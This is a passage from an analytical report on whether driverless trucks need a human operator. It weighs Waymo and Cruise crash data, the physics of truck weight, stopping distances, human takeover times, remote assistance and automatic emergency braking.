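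The union could have made its argument without this case. By that August the fire chief had counted about 55 reports of trouble with driverless cars near emergency crews, according to FireRescue1. Three days after the man's death, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck at an intersection. Cruise said its car had entered on a green light, and it agreed to the DMV's request to halve its San Francisco fleet.

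### Waymo's much better record

Waymo, a sister company of Google, offers the strongest evidence against the union's view of robotaxis. Its researchers calculate how often its cars crash per mile with nobody behind the wheel, then compare that with a human rate based on police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. Waymo knows its own mileage, which is the main thing missing from the federal data.

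An early analysis of Waymo's cars found 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 57% fewer crashes reported to police, according to HeySoCal's *Labor unions, LA officials back bill aimed at regulating driverless cars*. It covered only 7.1 million miles, and the injury figure was based on about three crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered far more miles and found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. By September 2025, Waymo's published total had reached 127 million miles, with 91% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

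These researchers work for Waymo, and the human rate depends on their judgment about matters such as how many minor injuries never reach the police. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead of police records and also found far fewer injuries, so the result is unlikely to come only from the choice of benchmark. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer, has cautioned that Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to settle whether they cause fewer deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, only about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles of human driving. Even so, Waymo's cars very probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same streets.

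Robotaxis also fail in ways that a careful human driver would not. In 2024 Waymo recalled nearly 700 cars after one hit a telephone pole. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, and Austin's school district kept recording similar violations after Waymo said it had updated the software. During a San Francisco power cut that December, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic signals, and remote staff fell behind in helping them. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a higher speed.

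These failures are consistent with the low crash rate. In the early analysis, human drivers had 2.78 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.41. At Waymo's rate, a fleet that drives 100 million miles would still have 41 injury crashes, any of which could make the news. An average can also hide a specific weakness. For example, illegally passing a school bus doesn't raise the injury crash rate unless someone gets hurt.

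Neither the robotaxi crash rate nor the robotaxi failures can be applied directly to trucks. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 278 injury crashes per 100 million miles, about eight times the rough figure of 35 for human-driven trucks. Truckers cover many more highway miles, where crashes are less frequent, and the two figures count injuries differently, so the gap does not mean that truckers are eight times better at driving. A driverless truck that matched Waymo's early rate of 41 would look slightly worse than human truckers. Waymo's studies also left out freeways, where driverless trucks mostly operate.

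### What carries over to trucks

In 2024, Finn said that after seeing what "small robotaxis" can do, California could not allow driverless vehicles ten times their weight without a human operator (California Insider's *California Looks to Restrict Large Autonomous Vehicles, Require Human Operator*). This inference from robotaxis to trucks holds only if truck software shares the robotaxis' weaknesses.

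Aurora's and Kodiak's driverless trucks almost certainly don't share the faults that led the Cruise robotaxi to drag the woman. Those faults were in Cruise's collision software and one map, and Aurora and Kodiak write their own software. Their trucks also meet few pedestrians on an interstate, though they have to detect hazards much farther ahead than robotaxis do.

The underlying problem still applies to trucks, since any driverless vehicle must work out what it has hit before deciding whether to move. Pulling over is usually the right choice on a highway, where a stopped truck is a hazard, and Aurora's software planned to do that after its trailer was sideswiped. But the vehicle may have hit a motorcyclist or someone thrown from another crash, and a long trailer has more places where a person could be trapped. A regulator could reasonably ask every truck developer to show how its system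 tells these cases apart.

Driverless trucks also share robotaxis' risk of stopping in traffic, and the danger may be greater for trucks. The San Francisco power cut showed that one event can stop many vehicles at once and overwhelm their remote support staff. A sudden interstate closure could do the same to a fleet of trucks, with traffic approaching at 65 miles per hour.

Emergency crews would have similar trouble with an empty truck at a crash scene. In a presentation to state regulators, San Francisco officials argued that eye contact, gestures and in-person conversation are much faster than a call to remote staff (City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023)). This favors having someone in the cab, but there are other remedies, such as a California bill that passed the state Senate in 2026 and would set requirements for remote assistants, local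 incident technicians and emergency response (California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026)).

The lesson about disclosure applies best to trucks, because it doesn't depend on the type of vehicle. A truck developer has the same reasons to play down a bad crash as Cruise had. Chris Griswold, another Teamsters leader, went further in April 2024 and said that "we cannot trust AV companies to be transparent" (Teamsters' *Bipartisan Lawmakers Vote to Support AV Legislation Protecting Public Safety, Good Jobs* (2024)). Cruise's conduct can't prove that every AV company is untrustworthy, but it is a good reason not to let safety depend on trusting them.

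A person in the cab would not stop a company from withholding crash details from regulators, because that person would work for the company. A Cruise contractor reached the scene within hours, took more than 100 photos and videos, and had some understanding that the car had dragged the woman. The images were in the company's database before 3 a.m., but Cruise told NHTSA and the DMV nothing about the dragging when it met them later that day. Automatic release of the vehicle's video and sensor data to regulators after any serious crash would have revealed it.

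## How much does a truck's weight matter, and would a person in the cab help?

A truck's weight makes its crashes deadlier for people outside it, but does not make its software more likely to cause a crash. A person in the cab could help a lot when the truck has stopped or is failing slowly, but would be much less reliable in a sudden emergency at highway speed.

### Sixteen times the weight

In 2024, Finn estimated that a truck weighs ten times as much as a robotaxi. In the Teamsters press release of August 2026, he raised that to as much as 16 times and said that the dangers "scale up exponentially". The higher figure is about right for a fully loaded tractor-trailer, which at 80,000 pounds weighs 16 times as much as a 5,000-pound robotaxi.

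A moving vehicle's energy is ½*mv*², so it grows in proportion to its mass, *m*, and to the square of its speed, *v*. At equal speed, the truck has 16 times the robotaxi's energy. If the truck is doing 65 miles per hour and the robotaxi 25, the truck has about 108 times the energy (16 × (65/25)²). Neither relationship is exponential, and Finn was probably using the word loosely to mean "a lot".

The energy figure also exaggerates the difference for someone in a car that gets hit, because a heavy truck keeps most of its energy and carries on. Suppose a vehicle of mass *M* hits a stationary car of mass *m* at speed *V*, and the two move on together. Momentum stays constant, so the car suddenly gains a speed of *V* × *M*/(*M* + *m*). For a 4,000-pound car hit at 40 miles per hour:

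| Striking vehicle | Energy compared with a robotaxi at equal speed | Speed the car gains |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi, 5,000 pounds | 1 | 22 mph |
| Small truck, 10,000 pounds | 2 | 29 mph |
| Delivery truck, 26,000 pounds | 5.2 | 35 mph |
| Loaded tractor-trailer, 80,000 pounds | 16 | 38 mph |

The struck vehicle's sudden change in speed predicts injury better than the striking vehicle's energy does. A tractor-trailer carries 16 times the energy of a robotaxi but causes a change in speed only 1.7 times as large. That difference is still serious, because the risk of death rises much faster than the change in speed.

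The difference between the truck and the robotaxi is larger in a line of stopped traffic. If each vehicle pushes along the cars it hits, the tractor-trailer is still doing about 35 miles per hour after three cars, while the robotaxi has slowed to 12. Weight makes almost no difference when either vehicle first hits a pedestrian, because both are so much heavier than a person that the impact depends mostly on speed and the shape of the front end. A truck's weight does matter a great deal if its wheels run over someone. Finn's best-known robotaxi example, the Cruise crash, involved a pedestrian, so weight is less relevant to it than he implies.

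### Stopping distance

Loaded tractor-trailers need 20% to 40% more distance to stop than cars, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. *Learning to safely share the road with trucks*, by the trucking columnist Roeth, gives a bigger gap, with a truck needing up to 525 feet to stop from 65 miles per hour and a car needing about 316.

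New trucks should be able to stop in less than 525 feet. NHTSA's federal brake standard requires nearly all new heavy tractors to stop within 250 feet from 60 miles per hour at full load, which is equivalent to about 293 feet from 65. A truck at 65 miles per hour covers 95 feet every second, so a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds 143 feet, for a total of about 436.

Bloch was right that automation will not give trucks better brakes. But the truck covers about a third of those 436 feet before the driver touches the pedal, and software that reacted a second sooner would shorten the stopping distance by 95 feet. The software would have to recognize the hazard from far enough away, which is harder than reacting quickly after recognizing it.

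A heavier truck does not always need more distance to stop. Empty trucks need more than loaded ones because their tires have less grip, according to the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Controlling Speed*, part of the state's driver manual.

### Who dies in truck crashes?

Crashes involving large trucks killed 5,340 people in the United States in 2024, and 83% of them were outside the truck, according to NHTSA's *Large Trucks* (2026). California's committee staff quoted the same share for 2020. IIHS found that in collisions between one truck and one passenger vehicle, 96% of the occupants who died were in the passenger vehicle.

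Weight is only part of the reason. Trucks also ride high enough for a car to slide underneath, which can crush the passenger compartment. *Large trucks*, an IIHS overview by Eric Teoh, describes a 1997 study in which researchers estimated that this happened in half of fatal crashes between large trucks and passenger vehicles. IIHS thinks side guards on trailers could save 160 to 220 people a year, whether or not a person is driving the truck.

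These figures support the union's concern for other motorists, who bear most of the risk without having agreed to it. But IIHS also counted 781 truck drivers among the dead in 2024, and the union's remedy of requiring an operator would expose someone to that risk who would otherwise not be in the truck.

### What weight can prove

The harm a truck does per mile is its crash rate multiplied by the average harm per crash. Weight increases the harm per crash, but it does so equally for driverless and human-driven trucks of the same size on the same road. Whether driverless trucks do more harm therefore depends mainly on how often they crash compared with human-driven trucks, and on what kinds of crashes they have. Greater weight increases both the harm from any extra crashes and the harm prevented by any avoided ones.

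A truck's weight justifies demanding stronger evidence of safety before anyone removes the driver. An undiscovered fault would do more damage in a tractor-trailer than in a robotaxi, and it could be in every truck that runs the software. A regulator could reasonably ask for more testing, more outside review and a slower rollout as weight and speed increase.

California's 10,000-pound threshold is a crude way to sort vehicles by how much damage they can do. According to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation, the DMV originally excluded heavier vehicles because they can do significantly more damage. But a truck just over the threshold weighs only twice as much as a robotaxi, and the union's bills would have required a person in it just as in a vehicle eight times heavier.

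A low weight threshold has some merit. In the collision example above, going from a robotaxi to a 10,000-pound truck makes up about 40% of the difference between a robotaxi and a tractor-trailer, and going to a 26,000-pound truck makes up almost 80%. Medium trucks, between 10,001 and 26,000 pounds, made up 31% of the large trucks in fatal crashes in 2024, according to NHTSA. So it makes sense to regulate them, but a person in the cab doesn't suddenly become necessary at 10,000 pounds.

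### What would the operator do?

The union and its allies want the operator to do more than take over when the technology fails. The California Labor Federation, a co-sponsor of AB 316, told the California Assembly Committee on Transportation that an operator could also respond to hackers and make human decisions in emergencies.

The committee's staff also argued that an operator could help with fires, since truck drivers must carry extinguishers. They cited 212,500 vehicle fires nationwide in 2018, which killed 560 people. Those figures cover all kinds of vehicles and don't show how many fires drivers put out, so they are weak evidence of how many lives an operator would save. Still, someone at the scene can tackle a small tire fire before a fire crew arrives.

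Federal rules require the driver of a truck stopped on a highway shoulder to set out reflective triangles, including one about 100 feet away toward approaching traffic. In December 2024 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucking, refused to exempt Aurora and Waymo from this requirement. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the Department of Transportation allowed it in October 2025 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, according to Land Line's *OOIDA tells regulators to pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle hype* (2025).

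OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, objected that beacons would not work within 500 feet of a curve and that a failing truck might lose power to them. Both objections are sensible, but a triangle 100 feet back gives a driver at 65 miles per hour only about one second of extra warning, so a bright beacon may well be better than a triangle on a straight road. A second system with its own power supply would address the concern about losing power without requiring a person aboard.

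A truck stopped in the road is a hazard. According to NHTSA, the truck was stopped in the road in 6.3% of fatal two-vehicle crashes involving a large truck in 2024. An operator who could drive a stalled truck out of the lane would remove that danger, which warning triangles and beacons can't do.

### Can a supervisor take over in time?

Research on automated cars supports Bloch's concession that a disengaged driver reacts differently. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, many in simulators, and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. Averages for different experimental conditions ranged from under one second to almost 20. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device such as a phone.

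In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 miles per hour. When asked to resume control with no emergency, the drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. The typical driver needed about four and a half seconds when only monitoring the car and about six when reading.

A truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 257 feet in 2.7 seconds and 572 feet in six. In most of these experiments an alert told people to take over, but the worst software failures may come with no alert. If the software does not recognize an overturned trailer, for example, that failure will not trigger an alert. The operator has to be watching the road and realize that the truck is not going to brake.

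People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved like a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. A truck operator might supervise for up to 11 hours, the federal limit on driving in a shift, and see far fewer failures than Mackworth's subjects saw jumps.

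The worst example on a public road happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) describes how the software first struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone and glanced up only about a second before impact.

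People supervising driver-assistance systems have missed much more obvious hazards. In *Statement of Catherine Chase* (2022), Chase told Congress about at least 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance hit vehicles at emergency scenes marked with lights, flares or cones. Chase leads Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and safety groups whose policy proposals the Teamsters support. She wanted cars to use cameras or other systems to check that drivers were paying attention, give quickly escalating alerts if they weren't, and slow or stop if they didn't respond.

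A trained truck operator should do better than a Tesla owner or a volunteer in a simulator. Companies can choose operators carefully, rotate them and watch for distraction. But AB 316 did not require monitoring of the operator's attention, and it should have, because it relied on the operator to prevent sudden crashes.

The operator would be much more useful when there are minutes to act. Suppose a sensor fails and the truck pulls onto a narrow shoulder, or a police officer waves traffic the wrong way down a ramp. In either case, the operator needs good judgment and the ability to drive, but not a fast reaction.

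### Help from a distance

Remote staff can do some of this work. When a driverless truck's system can't determine what to do, the truck can slow or stop and send a request for help. A person looking through its cameras can then confirm that a lane is closed or approve a route around an obstacle. *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Benjamin Fong, 2026) describes such requests as a normal part of Level 4 driving, even though nobody is in the cab.

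Remote staff cannot be relied on to prevent a sudden collision. They would have the same trouble staying alert as someone in the cab, plus any delay in the connection. At highway speed, a truck travels 48 feet during a half-second delay. Remote staff also cannot put out a fire, help an injured motorist or move a truck whose controls have failed, and they can do nothing if the connection drops.

Bloch's proposal of one remote monitor per truck would prevent a backlog like the one Waymo's remote staff faced during the San Francisco power cut. But it would also remove much of the labor saving and would not solve the problem of reaction time. A company that shares staff among trucks should instead have to show that it can handle many calls at once, and that its trucks can reach a safe place when nobody answers.

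Developers mostly rely on the truck to handle its own failures. In *Testimony of Nat Beuse* (2022), Aurora's safety chief said the company's system was designed to detect faults and respond safely to them. Backup brakes, steering and computers can take over in milliseconds, so they handle a sudden hardware failure better than a supervisor would. They do not help if the primary and backup systems have the same software mistake.

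### Are human drivers the problem?

The industry replies that human drivers are themselves a safety risk. Farrah told a House subcommittee in September 2023 that human error, including speeding and fatigue, is a major contributor to crashes, and that automated trucks "do not drive distracted or tired". A federal study of 967 truck crashes found that something a driver did or failed to do was the critical reason for 88% of them, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. But that figure includes errors by drivers of the other vehicles, whom a driverless truck would not replace.

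More recent data are fairly favorable to truck drivers. In fatal crashes in 2022, officials recorded at least one driver-related factor, such as speeding or carelessness, for 33% of truck drivers and 54% of passenger vehicle drivers, according to FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025). The shares in 2020 were 32% and 55%. In 2022 officials recorded distraction for 4.8% of the truck drivers and impairment of any kind for another 4.8%, including the 1.2% who were asleep or fatigued.

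For 63% of the trucks, the critical event before the crash was another vehicle, a person, an animal or an object in or entering the truck's lane. For 24%, it was the truck's own movement or loss of control. FMCSA warns that the underlying data do not establish cause or fault.

Thomas Black, a Bloomberg columnist who favors driverless trucks, reached a similar result in *Driverless trucks can save lives on America's roads* (2026). He used federal data on trucks over 19,500 pounds and found that in collisions with other vehicles, the other motorist was three times as likely as the truck driver to be responsible. Truck drivers were probably responsible for crashes that killed about 800 of the 4,100 people who died in crashes involving these trucks in 2024. On those numbers, eliminating every truck driver's mistake would prevent about a fifth of the deaths. Black argues that software could prevent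 more by reacting faster to other people's mistakes.

The official figures probably understate truckers' errors. Police cannot test for tiredness as they can for alcohol, and when a truck and a car collide fatally, the trucker is usually the one who survives to give an account. In 2005 surveys in Pennsylvania and Oregon, about one in five long-distance drivers admitted to dozing at the wheel in the past month. Teoh also cites research finding that truckers who have driven for more than eight hours are twice as likely to crash. Automated trucks therefore have a real advantage in not getting tired, though nobody knows how large it is.

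### How many crashes could software prevent?

The most careful attempt to quantify the human-error argument came from IIHS in 2020. Its researchers examined more than 5,000 crashes and sorted the drivers' mistakes into five categories: perception, prediction, decision-making, vehicle control and incapacitation. They then assumed that every vehicle on the road was self-driving, with sensors that never failed. Better perception alone would have prevented 23% of the crashes, and eliminating incapacitation from alcohol, sleep or illness would have prevented another 10%.

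The remaining two-thirds of crashes might still happen if the software took the same risks as people. Decisions such as speeding contributed to about 40% of the crashes. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group that includes self-driving companies, replied that the companies' vehicles are designed to avoid these errors too and could prevent 72% of crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020).

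California's committee staff used the IIHS estimate to cast doubt on the industry's safety claims, but the estimate was never an upper limit on what automation can do. Waymo's cars have since reduced injury crashes on city streets by far more than a third, probably in part because they drive cautiously. Neither number can be applied to trucks. IIHS assumed that all other cars were self-driving too, while a driverless truck will share the road for decades with people who speed and drift into its lane.

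### Automatic braking with a driver aboard

Some of the software's advantages are available without removing the driver. Automatic emergency braking detects a likely collision ahead and brakes if the driver does not. Teoh estimated in 2021 that it cut the rate of front-to-rear crashes among trucks of at least 33,000 pounds by 41%, and that warning systems alone cut it by 44%. When either system intervened but the truck still crashed, the truck had lost about half its speed, and therefore about three-quarters of its kinetic energy, by the time of impact.

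The effect on deaths would be smaller. Of the 2,511 people killed in passenger vehicles in two-vehicle truck crashes in 2024, only 149 were in a car that a truck hit from behind, according to IIHS. If no truck already had automatic braking, a 41% reduction would save about 60 of them, plus some of the people killed when trucks hit lines of traffic. Head-on collisions killed far more, and automatic braking in a truck is of limited help against a car coming the other way.

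In 2021, Congress ordered regulators to require automatic emergency braking on trucks over 26,000 pounds, and in 2023 regulators proposed requiring it on new vehicles over 10,000 pounds. As the technology spreads, trucks with human drivers will become safer, so driverless trucks will have to beat a better safety record than today's.

Automatic braking also divides the work more sensibly than the union's operator would. The person drives and stays engaged, while the machine does the constant watching that people do badly. An operator supervising an ADS would have to do that watching, looking for the system's rare mistakes. Automatic braking also makes mistakes, as Bloch said it had for union members in snow, but a driver who is already in control is better placed to deal with them.
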